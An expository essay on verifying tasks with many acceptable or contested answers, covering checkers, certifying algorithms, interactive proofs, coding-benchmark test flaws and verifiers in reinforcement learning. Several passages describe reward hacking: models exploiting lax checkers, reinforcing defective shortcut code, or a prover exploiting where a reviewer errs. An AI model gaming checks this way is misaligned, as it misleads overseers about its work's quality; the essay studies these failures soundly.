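# Verification when many outputs are acceptable and correctness is contested

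## Verification, acceptable answers and contested standards

Verification means testing an answer that someone else produced, often one the tester could not have produced. Examples include a referee reading a proof and a program running a student's code against test cases. Theoretical computer science defines verification more precisely, as a weak but trusted party testing the claims of a strong party that may be lying. People who build and oversee AI systems have adopted the idea because they increasingly have to judge work they could not easily have done themselves. The clearest results assume that each question has one correct answer and that everyone agrees what makes an answer correct, but at least one of these assumptions fails for many useful tasks.

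For example, a school might have four exams, A, B, C and D, to schedule in three slots. Some students take both A and B, some take both B and C, and some take both C and D, so the exams in each of these pairs must be in different slots. There are 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 ways to assign the exams to slots. Of these, 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 24 are valid, because A can go in any of the three slots, and B, C and D can each go in either of the two slots not used by the exam listed just before it.

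So the request "give me a valid timetable" has 24 correct answers. Computer scientists describe such a task as a *relation*, the set of all pairs of input and acceptable output. Here the input is the list of exams, slots and clashes, and the relation pairs it with each of the 24 timetables. A *function* is a relation with exactly one output per input. "How many valid timetables are there?" is a function, and its only correct output for this input is 24. A *checker* is a fixed program that accepts or rejects an output. To check a timetable, it needs three comparisons (A with B, B with C, C with D) and no model answer.

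So far everyone accepts the same rule. Now suppose the staff also want the last slot empty, so that marking can start early, while the students want nobody to sit exams in two consecutive slots. Each group now has its own *standard*, a rule for which outputs are acceptable, and each standard defines its own relation. The staff accept 2 of the 24 timetables, one with A and C in the first slot and B and D in the second, and one with the pairs swapped. The students also accept 2, which use the first and third slots in the same way. No timetable meets both standards. If the staff asked only that exam D stay out of the last slot, they would accept 16 of the 24, and the students would accept one of those. A programmer could write a checker for any of these standards in a few minutes, but somebody would still have to decide which one to run.

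### Why checking can be easier than solving

Scheduling four exams is easy, and so is scheduling any number of exams whose clashes form a chain, because each exam only needs a different slot from the one before it. For arbitrary patterns of clashes, every known method for finding a valid timetable can, on bad cases, take time that grows exponentially with the number of exams. Forty exams and three slots allow about 12 billion billion assignments, but checking a proposed timetable takes at most 780 comparisons, one for each clashing pair.

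*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (Aaronson, 2011) gives the standard account of the gap between finding a solution and recognising one. Theorists call a method efficient if its running time grows no faster than some polynomial in the size of the problem, such as *n*², and inefficient if it grows exponentially, like 2ⁿ. P is the class of problems that an efficient method can solve. NP is the class for which an efficient method can recognise a solution, however hard it is to find one; Sudoku and the factoring of large numbers are familiar examples. Nobody has proved that the two classes differ, though nearly all complexity theorists assume they do. Aaronson traces the question to a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, in which Kurt Gödel asked how fast a machine could find out whether a mathematical statement has a proof of at most *n* symbols. The machine could try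 all 2ⁿ strings and check each one, but at *n* = 1,000 it would not finish before the universe ran down.

The claim that checking is easier is therefore a conjecture, and it concerns problems whose solutions are easy to recognise. It can fail for other problems. For example, it is easy to write a program that halts, but no algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts. A customer can partly avoid this difficulty by accepting only programs that obviously halt. Adversaries cause more trouble, because a checker has to search a whole piece of software for a flaw that someone may have hidden in any one place. Once a third party points to the flaw, though, confirming it is usually quick.

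Language models also show a gap between checking an answer and producing one. *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (2026) offers an intuition for this gap in reasoning tasks: a model must discover a coherent chain of deductions to generate a solution, but only has to test whether a proposed chain is valid to verify one. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found something similar for facts. They trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the name of a cure for a made-up disease, and the models consistently learned to confirm a fact before they could state it unprompted. A yes-or-no question is easier to get right by luck, and the study allows for that. If one candidate answer in ten is wrong, a model that always replies "correct" scores 90%, so a useful verifier has to score higher.

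Davidson and colleagues distinguish these factual and computational gaps from an aesthetic one. Readers recognise great prose they could never write, and models can prefer a stronger model's output to their own without being able to match it. Nobody has an objective measurement of aesthetic quality, so it is much harder to say that the checker got it right.

### How overseers of AI rely on checking

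Most tests of whether AI agents can do AI research use an automatic checker, usually called a verifier. The agent tries to improve a fixed measure, such as the speed of a training run, and a program scores the result. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) grant that this makes the tests objective, repeatable and easy to scale. But the tests cover only tasks whose success can be reduced to measures fixed in advance. They leave out choosing which hypotheses to pursue, as well as recognising that an approach has failed and starting again.

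Checkers also provide rewards in training. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for a method in which a program checks a model's answer to a question and gives a fixed reward if it is correct and nothing if it is wrong. The training algorithm then makes rewarded answers more likely. The program replaces a reward model, a learned predictor of what people would prefer.

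Early versions of the loop mostly compared mathematical answers with a reference answer or ran code against tests. He, Weir and colleagues (2026) argued in *ReSyn* that many reasoning problems have several valid solutions, and that specifying how to verify a solution is often more natural than supplying one. They therefore paired each question with a checking program instead of a reference answer. A language model wrote the programs, and 418 problem generators remained after filtering. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on about 16,000 of the resulting questions improved from 65.9 to 75.2 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks.

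One of their generators presents a grid of numbers and requires the smallest total along any path across it, rather than the path itself. Several paths can tie for the smallest total, but the total is a single number, so this wording turns a relation with several acceptable answers into a function with one. The checking program computes the total from scratch, so checking an answer takes no less computation than solving the problem. The check is useful only because the calculation is easy for ordinary code and awkward for a language model reasoning in words.

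Researchers have begun to measure the limits of these methods. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) says that checkable rewards usually capture a narrow notion of quality, and concludes that human feedback remains necessary for subjective or context-dependent tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) trained models on each kind of prompt, with rewards from either a checker or a reward model. Gains in mathematics and code hardly depended on the choice. On open-ended tasks, models rewarded by a checker stopped improving at some point whatever prompts they trained on, and further gains required a reward model. The experiments covered only single-turn answers, so they don't show whether the results hold for long agentic tasks.

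This matters more in late 2026 than it did a year earlier. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) observe that AI systems have made rapid progress on tasks where success is easy to verify, and see a "growing chasm" between performance on those tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, overseers have the weakest tools for judging quality in the work that most needs careful judgment.

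### Provers, verifiers and their guarantees

In a proof system, the *prover* is the strong, untrusted party that makes a claim, and the *verifier* is the weaker, trusted party that tests it. For example, a scheduling company that claims its timetable is valid is a prover, and a student who checks the three clashing pairs is a verifier. *Completeness* is the guarantee that a prover can get correct claims accepted, so a company with a valid timetable can always convince the student. *Soundness* is the guarantee that the verifier rejects false claims with high probability, whatever the prover does. In this example, the company cannot get a clashing timetable past the student.

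The timetable itself serves as evidence, but Aaronson describes a claim for which no such convenient evidence may exist. Merlin, an all-powerful but untrustworthy wizard, wants to convince King Arthur that two networks of about 10,000 nodes each are different, and not the same network with its nodes relabelled. Arthur secretly picks one of the two, shuffles its nodes, and asks Merlin which one he started from. If the networks differ, Merlin can always tell, which gives completeness. If they are the same, the shuffled copy doesn't reveal which one Arthur picked, so Merlin can only guess. He answers correctly in one round with probability 1/2 and in all of ten rounds with probability 1/1,024, which gives soundness. The argument assumes that Merlin cannot watch Arthur choose and shuffle the network.

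Arthur's question, like every question in the classical definition, has one right answer. *Security, Fault Tolerance, and Communication Complexity in Distributed Systems* (2021) notes that the definition extends easily to proofs that *f*(*x*) = *y* for a function *f*. When a relation allows 24 acceptable outputs, a prover can show that *y* is one of them without showing the verifier why it chose *y* over the other 23.

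The classical definition also assumes that the verifier carries out every check exactly. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) studies a person who reviews a model's answer and may make mistakes. It examines whether earlier guarantees limit false acceptance for every strategy the prover might adopt, or only the average error over some collection of tasks. A limit on average error protects much less well, since a prover that learns where the reviewer tends to make mistakes can exploit them.

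Programs that check answers also make errors. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of checker errors in training, an audit of 226,000 rejected answers found that 38.5% were correct, most often differing from the reference answer in language, formatting or notation. Rejecting correct answers is a failure of completeness. The review also describes a failure of soundness that a model in training could learn to exploit, in which a checker accepted answers that were off by one whenever the reference answer was 10,000 or more.

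### Oracles, judges and rubrics

When nobody can write a checker, verification has to rely on human judgment at some point. Theorists model this judgment as an *oracle*, a source of answers that a protocol can query but not inspect. For example, a head teacher serves as an oracle for a scheduling program by answering "yes" or "no" to a proposed timetable without giving reasons.

A *judge* is a language model or person that grades outputs where no checker exists. Davidson and colleagues used a small Gemini model as a judge because the models under test phrased the same answer in different ways, and exact matching would have missed some of them. In their experiments, models retrained on an updated fact began to state the new answer, but when asked to verify answers, they confirmed both the new one and the old one. A judge with this flaw would accept two answers to a question that has only one,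 so its acceptance of several answers is not evidence that several are acceptable.

A *rubric* is a list of weighted criteria that are judged separately and combined into a score. For the timetable, "no clashes" might carry most of the weight and "a rest day before exam D" a little. *Into the Unknown* (2026) applied a rubric to open scientific problems. Nine AI agents each attempted the research behind 15 papers, and 128 of the 135 submissions lacked adequate versions of the required files and records, such as a plan written before the evaluation runs. A grader can check whether these are adequate without knowing the right scientific answer.

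### Four situations

A standard can accept one output or several, whether or not the people concerned all hold it. A *contested task* is one for which they hold different standards.

| | Everyone holds the same standard | People hold different standards |
|---|---|---|
| One acceptable output | Name the capital of France | Accept or reject this conference paper |
| Many acceptable outputs | Produce a timetable without clashes | Write a good research paper on this question |

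To check an answer naming the capital of France, a checker only has to compare it with a reference answer, allowing for some variation in spelling. For the timetable, the same method would reject 23 of the 24 correct answers, so the checker has to test whether an answer follows the rule, which nobody disputes.

A conference must either accept or reject a paper, and reviewers disagree about which decision is right. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, sent the same papers to two separate committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis and colleagues report that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been rerun. Different standards do not explain all of this disagreement. Conferences match reviewers to papers automatically, and some reviewers know little about the topic. The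 figures do not show how much of it comes from different views of what makes a good paper and how much from careless reading.

Many different papers could answer the same research question well, and experts would not all agree on which ones did. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the research questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, and asked the original authors to grade the results. The original authors gave overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both papers. This design uses a single standard, that of people who had already answered the question in their own way, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that these graders might favour their own approach. Any such bias probably made no difference with papers this weak, but the choice of grader would matter much more for a borderline paper, which newer models may well produce.

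### Hard to check is a different problem

A task can be very hard to check even when it has only one answer and the standard of correctness is uncontested. Whether Arthur's two networks differ is a matter of fact, and so is whether a million lines of code contain a way for an attacker to read the password file. People who disagree about such a question agree on what would settle it. More time, more computing power or a cleverer protocol helps. Merlin's game, for example, reduced a question that Arthur had no sure way of answering to a few rounds of shuffling.

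The disputed timetable is the reverse case. Staff and students can each run both checkers instantly and get identical results, but still disagree about which timetable to post. More computation won't resolve this. Some tasks are difficult in both ways. A forecast of what a new exam policy will do over ten years is hard to check, and parents and teachers may also disagree about which effects would count as success.

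It can take work to tell which kind of difficulty one is facing. Two graders who give the same essay different marks may value different things, or one of them may have missed a mistake. Showing them any mistake that one of them missed is an easy way to start finding out.

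## Checkers that accept any valid output

*Reference matching*, which compares an answer with a single stored one, rejects 23 of the school's 24 valid timetables. A looser matcher could ignore the order of the slots and compare only which exams share a slot. The 24 timetables fall into four groups of six, and those within each group differ only in slot order, so this matcher accepts 6 and still rejects 18.

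The school could store all 24, but longer lists soon become impractical. *CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of putting *n* tasks in an order that obeys rules such as "task 3 comes before task 5". Up to *n*! orders can be valid, which for 20 tasks is about 2.4 billion billion. A checker can instead test the proposed order against each rule.

Reference matching tests whether an output *y* equals a reference *r*. The ordering checker tests whether the pair (*x*, *y*) belongs to the relation, so it needs the input *x* as well as *y*, but no stored answer.

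### Checking a result without trusting the program

In the late 1980s Manuel Blum proposed checking each result of a program as it appears, instead of proving the whole program correct. *Designing Programs that Check Their Work* (Blum and Kannan, 1995) developed the idea into a theory. *Fast Checkers for Cryptography* (Kompella and Adleman, 1991) gives Blum's definition of a checker, which receives an input and a confidence level *k* and can run the program *P* any number of times. The checker must answer "correct" with probability at least 1 − 1/2ᵏ if *P* is right on every input, and "buggy" with at least that probability if *P* is wrong on this input. If *P* is right on this input but wrong on another, the checker may give either answer.

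Any solvable problem has a trivial checker, which runs a program known to be correct and compares the results. Kompella and Adleman therefore also require the checker's own work to take much less time than solving the problem. The grid-path checker described earlier, which recomputes the smallest total, would not qualify.

Kompella and Adleman's example is the remainder when *aᵇ* is divided by *m*, a calculation that RSA encryption depends on. Since *aᵇ* × *aᶠ* = *aᵇ⁺ᶠ*, the checker can pick a random *f*, run the program to get the remainders of *aᶠ* and *aᵇ⁺ᶠ* too, and test whether the three results are consistent. Suppose a program returns 5 as the remainder when 3⁴ is divided by 7, when the true remainder is 4. With *f* = 2, the program correctly returns 2 for 3² and 1 for 3⁶. But 5 × 2 = 10 leaves remainder 3, not 1, so at least one of the answers is wrong. A program could also give wrong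 answers that are consistent with each other, so the checker first runs tests to establish that the program is right for most exponents. For an exponent of 1,024 binary digits, the fastest method Kompella and Adleman knew takes on the order of 1,000 multiplications. The number of calls their checker makes to the program grows with the base-2 logarithm of the number of digits, which here is 10, though each step has to be repeated for confidence.

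Blum's definition compares *P* with a function, so it assumes each input has one correct output. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) uses a framework that also covers relations, which allow several correct outputs per input, and it requires more of the program so that the checker can be simpler. A *certifying algorithm* takes an input *x* and returns an output *y* with a *witness* *w*, which is evidence that *y* is correct for *x*. A separate checker reads all three and accepts or rejects.

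For example, the school might ask whether its exams fit into two slots. With the original clashes the answer is "yes", and the witness is a timetable with A and C in one slot and B and D in the other. If some students also take both A and C, the answer becomes "no", and the witness is the loop of clashes A–B, B–C, C–A. Exams around a loop would have to alternate between the two slots, which is impossible when the loop has an odd number of exams. The checker only has to confirm that these three clashes appear in the input. Every set of exams that doesn't fit into two slots contains an odd loop, but the school doesn't need to know this to trust the "no".

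Someone must still prove that whenever the checker accepts (*x*, *y*, *w*), *y* is a correct output for *x*. McConnell and colleagues also require, informally, that the check be easy to carry out and that this proof be simple. If the proof could be hard, a program could output a complete record of its own run as the witness. The record is easy to check, but proving that it guarantees a correct output amounts to proving the program correct. If the check could be hard, the checker could ignore the witness and decide directly whether *y* is correct, which may mean solving the original problem.

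The implication is a form of soundness. It holds even if the program is buggy or malicious, because the checker rejects any output that lacks a valid witness. It covers only the output that was checked, and the same program may fail on the next input.

Checkers of this kind can be much shorter than the programs they check. In LEDA, a software library that two of the paper's authors helped build, the program for finding the largest possible set of non-overlapping pairs in a network has 280 lines of code, and its checker has 26. The program that tests whether a network can be drawn without any connections crossing has 900 lines, and its checkers have 130. Shorter programs are also easier to prove correct. Rizkallah's *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* reports earlier work that verified LEDA checkers with the help of Isabelle/HOL, software for building and checking formal proofs.

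### Specifications are relations

Formal verification proves that a program meets its specification on every permitted input. The specification's *precondition* defines which inputs the program must handle, and its *postcondition* defines which outputs are acceptable for each of them. The postcondition is therefore a relation in the sense used here. If a program has to sort students by surname and two of them are called Smith, a postcondition that mentions only surnames allows either Smith to come first. A proof that the program meets this postcondition holds whichever order the program produces.

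The proof doesn't show that the postcondition matches what its author meant. McConnell and colleagues mention a common pitfall with sorting. A checker that tests only whether the output list is in order would accept 1, 2, 3 or an empty list as the sorted version of 9, 4, 7. The postcondition must also require that the output contain the same elements as the input.

Similarly, comparing A with B, B with C and C with D is enough to check the timetable only if something else guarantees that every exam is in one of the three slots. Otherwise a program can pass all three comparisons by giving each of the four exams its own slot. A weak postcondition is a relation that is too large, and a verified program is allowed to return any unwanted output it contains.

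A checker may also rely on a precondition that takes too long to check. Binary search looks for a number in a sorted list by repeatedly halving the part left to search. If the number is missing, the program can return two neighbouring entries, one smaller and one larger, as a witness. These prove that the number is missing only if the list is sorted, and checking that would take far longer than the search. In such cases, McConnell and colleagues accept the weaker guarantee that either the input broke the precondition or the output is correct.

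### Correct answers that checkers reject

Many datasets for training and testing coding models come from programming contests. A grader judges a submitted program by running it on a set of test inputs and checking each output. *AetherCode* (2025) uses two standard measures of a grader's accuracy. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct programs that pass, and the *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect programs that fail. These rates measure completeness and soundness on a sample of programs, whereas a proof would cover every program.

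CodeContests, a widely used dataset, shows how reducing false positives can increase false negatives. Incorrect programs could pass because there were too few tests. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) reports that altering existing test inputs to make new ones and filtering the problems cut the estimated false positive rate from 62% to 4%. Wang and colleagues later found that only 67.1% of the generated tests obeyed the rules of their problems. A correct program can crash or print nonsense on an input that the problem statement rules out, and so be rejected.

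Wang and colleagues measured the effect on 10,166 problems, using 1.72 million real submissions already judged correct or incorrect. On more than 4,000 of the problems, the CodeContests tests passed at most 10% of the correct submissions. They give two main causes, the invalid inputs and the lack of custom checkers for problems with several valid outputs, but do not say how much each contributed. For each problem, their replacement uses language models to write a test generator, a program that checks the inputs, and a checker for the outputs. It roughly doubled the number of problems on which both rates reached a given threshold.

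*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) has a dataset of 26,600 contest problems, and its default check compares two outputs as strings. This was not enough for 25.4% of the problems, for example because the answer was a set whose elements could come in any order, or a sequence of moves that only had to reach a goal. Custom checkers can also be wrong. For the 1,000 problems of this kind in its evaluation, *CodeHacker* (2026) had to use improved checkers because the original ones gave false verdicts.

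Mathematical answers are difficult to match for two reasons. The first is that the same answer can be written in different ways, such as 1/2 and 0.5. A program can often recognise that these are equal by converting both to a standard form. The second is that some questions have several correct answers. If a question asks for a function whose derivative is 2*x*, then *x*² and *x*² + 5 are both correct, although they are different functions. A matcher that compares answers with the reference *x*² would reject *x*² + 5, even if it recognised every equal expression. A checker that differentiates the answer would accept both.

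The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) warns that Math-Verify, a popular rule-based checker, can fail on unusual formatting and on problems with multiple answers. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that rule-based checkers for mathematics are usually right when they accept an answer but often reject correct ones. It therefore tested having a language model recheck only the answers that the rules reject. This adds the language model's own mistakes, which need separate treatment.

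Software tests can also amount to reference matching. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 tasks from open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the code from before it was fixed, and must write a patch (a change to the code) that solves the problem. Hidden tests then check the patch, and many of these tests came from the developers who wrote the original fix. In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), at least six engineers reviewed each of 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. The engineers found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required details of one particular solution, and in 18.8% they checked for features that the description never mentioned.

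In one task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentions. A patch that solves the problem but gives the function a different name fails before the tests check its behaviour. The 59.4% applies only to tasks that were difficult for o3, and flawed tests make a task difficult. Still, it amounts to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole benchmark.

Tests this strict also reward a model for remembering the original fix. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description didn't explicitly specify, and the model recalled in its reasoning roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

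### Poor programs that pass

He, Choi and colleagues report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, another contest dataset, are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass the CodeContests tests are correct but too slow for the original contest. Random inputs don't expose every slow program. For example, a program might add up the distances from every point in a tree to its root by tracing each path separately. This is fast enough on random trees, because their paths are short, but extremely slow on a tree that is one long chain, so someone has to think of including a chain in the tests.

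*AetherCode* combined generated tests with expert work until the tests classified every program in its collection correctly. This is a strong result for that collection, but the tests may still misjudge a program with a mistake not found there.

Ordinary software can also pass its tests and still be unfit to use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, examined this in its *Research Update* (2025). An agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects and passed the original developers' tests 38% of the time. METR's staff then reviewed 15 of its patches by hand, including four that had passed all the tests. None was ready to merge into the project. All four passing patches lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, and one got the core behaviour wrong. The reviewers, who were not the projects' own developers, roughly estimated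 that these four patches needed 26 minutes of further work on average.

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) was larger and used better-placed judges: four maintainers, who decide what goes into a project. They reviewed 296 patches from five models without knowing which patches came from AI. They also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. METR divided the models' acceptance rates by this figure, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with maintainers than with the automatic tests. About half of the patches that passed the tests would not have been merged.

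Some of these rejections were over style or the project's conventions, which another maintainer might have been more forgiving about. Others were for patches that broke unrelated code or did not fix the problem, which the tests should have caught. METR also cautions that each agent had only one attempt and could not respond to comments as a human contributor would. The newest model in the study dates from September 2025, so the gap may well differ for current models.

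METR's maintainers also reviewed a few patches that the tests had rejected, and found a wrongly rejected one for only 1 of 27 issues. This is compatible with OpenAI's much higher figure because METR checked whether particular rejected patches were good, while OpenAI checked whether the tests could reject a good patch, and chose tasks that a model often failed.

OpenAI recommended the newer SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. It later estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were also broken, and withdrew the recommendation. Some tests were too strict and others too lax. Human reviewers identified tests that accepted incomplete fixes as the main problem in 9.4% of all tasks; the figure was 4.1% in a review that relied mostly on AI agents.

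### What the errors do in training

Wrong verdicts during training change the model, whereas in a benchmark they only distort a score. In a typical setup, used by Wang and colleagues, the model writes several answers to the same question, and each answer earns +1 if it passes every test and −1 if it doesn't. The training algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and divides by the standard deviation. It then makes answers with a positive result more likely and those with a negative result less likely.

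Suppose a model produces eight valid timetables, and a reference matcher gives a reward of 1 to the one that matches its reference and −1 to the others. The average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.66. The matching timetable's normalised reward is (1 + 0.75) / 0.66, or about +2.6, and each of the others gets about −0.4. The algorithm therefore steers the model away from seven valid timetables. A checker that tested for clashes would give all eight the same reward, so the algorithm would not favour any of them.

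If the matcher accepts none of the eight answers, they all earn −1 and the model learns nothing from the question. Roughly the same would happen with the 4,000 CodeContests problems whose tests reject nearly every correct program. A checker that accepts only a few favoured answers instead teaches the model to imitate them.

False acceptances instead reinforce defective programs. Suppose that one of eight programs is sound, three have a defect that the tests miss, and four fail. The average reward is now 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so all four passing programs get +1. Together, the defective programs receive three times as much reinforcement as the sound one. If the defect also saves effort, for example by skipping an awkward case, the model will tend to produce it more and more often. METR warned in a 2025 study that optimising against automatic scores may make reward hacking worse.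 An error rate measured on ordinary programs can underestimate the rate during training, because training favours whatever the checker accepts.

Better checking seems to help. Wang and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model with the old tests and, separately, on a selection of problems with accurate new tests. On a separate benchmark, the success rate rose from 78.6% with the old tests to 81.2% with the new ones for medium problems, and from 32.9% to 34.0% for hard problems. The new tests had better inputs as well as custom checkers, so the experiment doesn't show which produced these modest gains. In mathematics, *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared training with rule-based and model-based checkers. The choice mattered most when answers were difficult to compare, and apparently much less for competition questions with numerical answers.

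### Writing the property down and testing it cheaply

All these methods require someone to write down the whole property that makes an output acceptable. For the timetable, that takes a few lines. For a patch that a maintainer would merge, much of the standard is known only to the maintainer, and METR points out that even the quality of documentation is hard to capture in a test. Adding tests brings the written property closer to the intended one only if each test checks for something every good solution has. The test that required `get_annotation` made the checker stricter but less accurate.

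The property must also be quick to test. Suppose the school wants a timetable that uses as few slots as possible. The original four exams fit in two slots, and the clash between A and B is a witness that one slot is too few. With hundreds of exams and arbitrary clashes, a checker can still quickly confirm that a ten-slot timetable is valid. But it may have no quick way to confirm that nine slots are too few, because no known kind of short witness exists in every such case.

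Optimality is easier to check for some optimisation problems. In linear programming, which maximises or minimises a quantity under constraints expressed as linear equations and inequalities, each problem has a companion problem. If solutions to the two problems have the same value, both are optimal, so the companion problem's solution serves as a witness for the original's. When no short witness is available, a verifier may still reach a verdict by questioning the prover, as in Arthur–Merlin protocols.

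## Interactive proofs for tasks with many correct outputs

A checker reads an output, along with any witness, and decides whether to accept it. In an interactive proof, the verifier also asks the prover questions and uses the replies to decide. Amit, Goldwasser and colleagues (2024), in *Models That Prove Their Own Correctness*, showed how to train a language model as the prover. Their *self-proving model* answers a question and then tries to convince a verifier that this particular answer is correct. The paper appeared at NeurIPS in 2025 as *A Theory for Worst-Case vs. Average-Case Guarantees for LLMs*.

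### Answering, then proving

Given an input *x*, the model first commits to an output *y*. The verifier then sends a query, the model replies, and after a fixed number of rounds the verifier accepts or rejects. People write the verifier for one task, as a program that must run in polynomial time. Earlier work on prover–verifier games also trained the verifier, but Amit and colleagues keep it fixed so that a person can prove guarantees about it from its specification.

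Their main definitions assume one correct output per input. *Completeness* requires that an *honest prover* always convince the verifier of the correct output. The *soundness error*, *s*, is an upper bound on the probability that the verifier accepts a wrong output. Ten rounds of Merlin's game had a soundness error of 1/1,024. The bound holds even if the prover has unlimited computing power and has read the verifier's code, as long as it cannot see the queries in advance.

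A trained model will not match the honest prover on every input. Amit and colleagues therefore define a model's *verifiability*, β, as the probability that the verifier accepts when the input is drawn from a given distribution and the model supplies both the output and the replies to the verifier. Unlike completeness and soundness, which are properties of the verifier that hold for every input, verifiability is an average over inputs for one model.

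Suppose the soundness error is 0.02 and the verifier accepts, on average, 900 of a model's answers to 1,000 questions. On average, at most 2% of the 1,000 answers, or 20, are incorrect but accepted, so at least 880 are correct. In general, the probability of a correct answer is at least the acceptance probability β minus the soundness error *s*, here 0.90 − 0.02 = 0.88.

This bound is cautious because it allows for as many false acceptances as if all 1,000 answers were wrong. If *w* answers are wrong, the verifier accepts at most 0.02*w* of them on average, so it can reach 900 acceptances only if *w* is at most 102. At least 898 answers are then correct, and only about two of the accepted ones can be wrong. There is no matching upper limit on the number of correct answers, because all 100 rejected answers might be correct but ones the model failed to prove.

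A user can infer little about a particular answer from a model's average accuracy of 90%. Soundness means that the verifier will probably reject that answer if it is wrong. But an accepted answer does not necessarily have a 98% chance of being right, because if the model always gets a certain question wrong, every answer the verifier accepts for that question is wrong.

The soundness error matters when users retry. Amit and colleagues suggest that a user whose answer is rejected should generate another or find a better model. With a soundness error of 0.02, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one of fifty independent wrong answers is up to 64%. Requiring each answer to pass two runs of the protocol cuts the soundness error to 0.0004 and that limit to about 2%.

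### A tolerance for near misses

Amit and colleagues extend the definitions to relations by using a *loss function*, which assigns each input-output pair a number from 0 to 1. The loss is 0 exactly when the output is acceptable. An honest prover must be able to get any output with loss 0 accepted with certainty. If the loss is above a chosen threshold λ, the verifier may accept with probability at most *s*, whatever the prover does. The definition sets no requirement for outputs with a loss above 0 but no higher than λ. By the same argument as before, a model with verifiability β produces an output with loss at most λ with probability at least β − *s*.

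For the school's original timetable, let the loss be the share of the four exams that must move to remove every clash. The 81 possible assignments divide as follows when λ is 1/4.

| Exams that must move | Loss | Assignments | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 24 | An honest prover can get them accepted |
| One | 1/4 | 48 | None |
| Two | 1/2 | 9 | The verifier rejects them, except with probability *s* |

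A verifier could satisfy this definition and still accept 72 assignments, 48 of which give some student two exams at once. Setting λ to 0 requires the verifier to reject all 57 invalid assignments. Completeness still applies to each of the 24 valid ones, so the honest prover must be able to prove any of them correct, whereas a self-proving model only has to do so for the one it produced.

A tolerance makes more sense for numerical answers. Amit and colleagues use the example of counting the primes up to *x*, for *x* below a billion. Someone who needs the count to within 100 can define the loss as the error divided by a billion, and set λ to 100 divided by a billion. There are 168 primes up to 1,000, so the verifier may accept an answer of 268 but must reject 269. Whoever picks the loss function sets the standard, and has to decide whether an error of 100 is tolerable at *x* = 1,000.

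The gap also lets a verifier skip most of the output. *Interactive proofs of proximity* (Rothblum, Vadhan and Wigderson, 2013) studied verifiers that read only a small part of an input. With high probability, such a verifier accepts every input that has a given property and rejects every input that is far from having it. Amit and colleagues note that their general definition includes these proofs. In this case, the loss is the share of an output's symbols that would have to change to make it acceptable, much like the share of exams that have to move.

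A verifier that reads only a sample needs a gap between acceptable outputs and those it must reject. Suppose an output has 10,000 entries, each right or wrong regardless of the others, and the verifier checks 500 at random. It will miss a single wrong entry 95% of the time, but if 100 entries are wrong, it will miss all of them less than 1% of the time.

Most properties do not split into separate entries like this, so the verifier needs a prover's help. Rothblum and colleagues proved that this help is enough for every problem in NC, a class of problems that parallel computers can solve very quickly. For an input of *n* symbols, the verifier reads roughly √*n* of them and exchanges messages of about the same total length. For a million symbols, that is about 1,000, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. Using fewer rounds requires more symbols. One of their protocols has only two rounds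 but needs roughly *n*^(3/4) symbols, or about 32,000 in this example. For certain kinds of network, they also showed how to prove with far fewer symbols that the nodes split into two groups with no connections inside either group, which is the same question as whether a set of exams fits into two slots.

### When no output is acceptable

A relation may also leave an input without any acceptable output. If all four exams clash with each other, three slots are too few, and a sound verifier with λ = 0 will reject any assignment the model proposes. But a user who sees only rejections cannot tell whether no timetable exists or the model is bad at finding one. The rejections would prove that no timetable exists only if the candidates included every possible assignment, and with forty exams there are far too many to check.

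Inputs with no acceptable output also limit verifiability. If they make up a tenth of all inputs, β cannot exceed 0.9 + 0.1*s*, however good the model is. A low β may therefore result from impossible requests as well as from a weak model.

One remedy is to allow "no valid timetable exists" as an output, with its own proof. Four exams that all clash with each other are a short proof that three slots are too few. Where no short proof is known, an interactive proof can replace it. Amit and colleagues cite Adi Shamir's 1992 theorem, which gives an interactive proof for any yes-or-no problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. A program can try assignments one at a time and reuse the same memory, so the theorem covers the claim that no timetable exists. The verifier's work stays polynomial, but the honest prover may need exponential time, so it is far from clear that anyone could train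 a model as the prover.

### Proving that nothing much better exists

A similar negative claim arises when a client pays a company to train a classifier. In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning*, Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues (2020) ask for a proof about the resulting classifier, because a company could run the agreed training program and still produce a bad one if the data were poor or the training got stuck. Many different classifiers may be acceptable, since the only requirement is that no classifier in an agreed class has an error rate more than ε lower.

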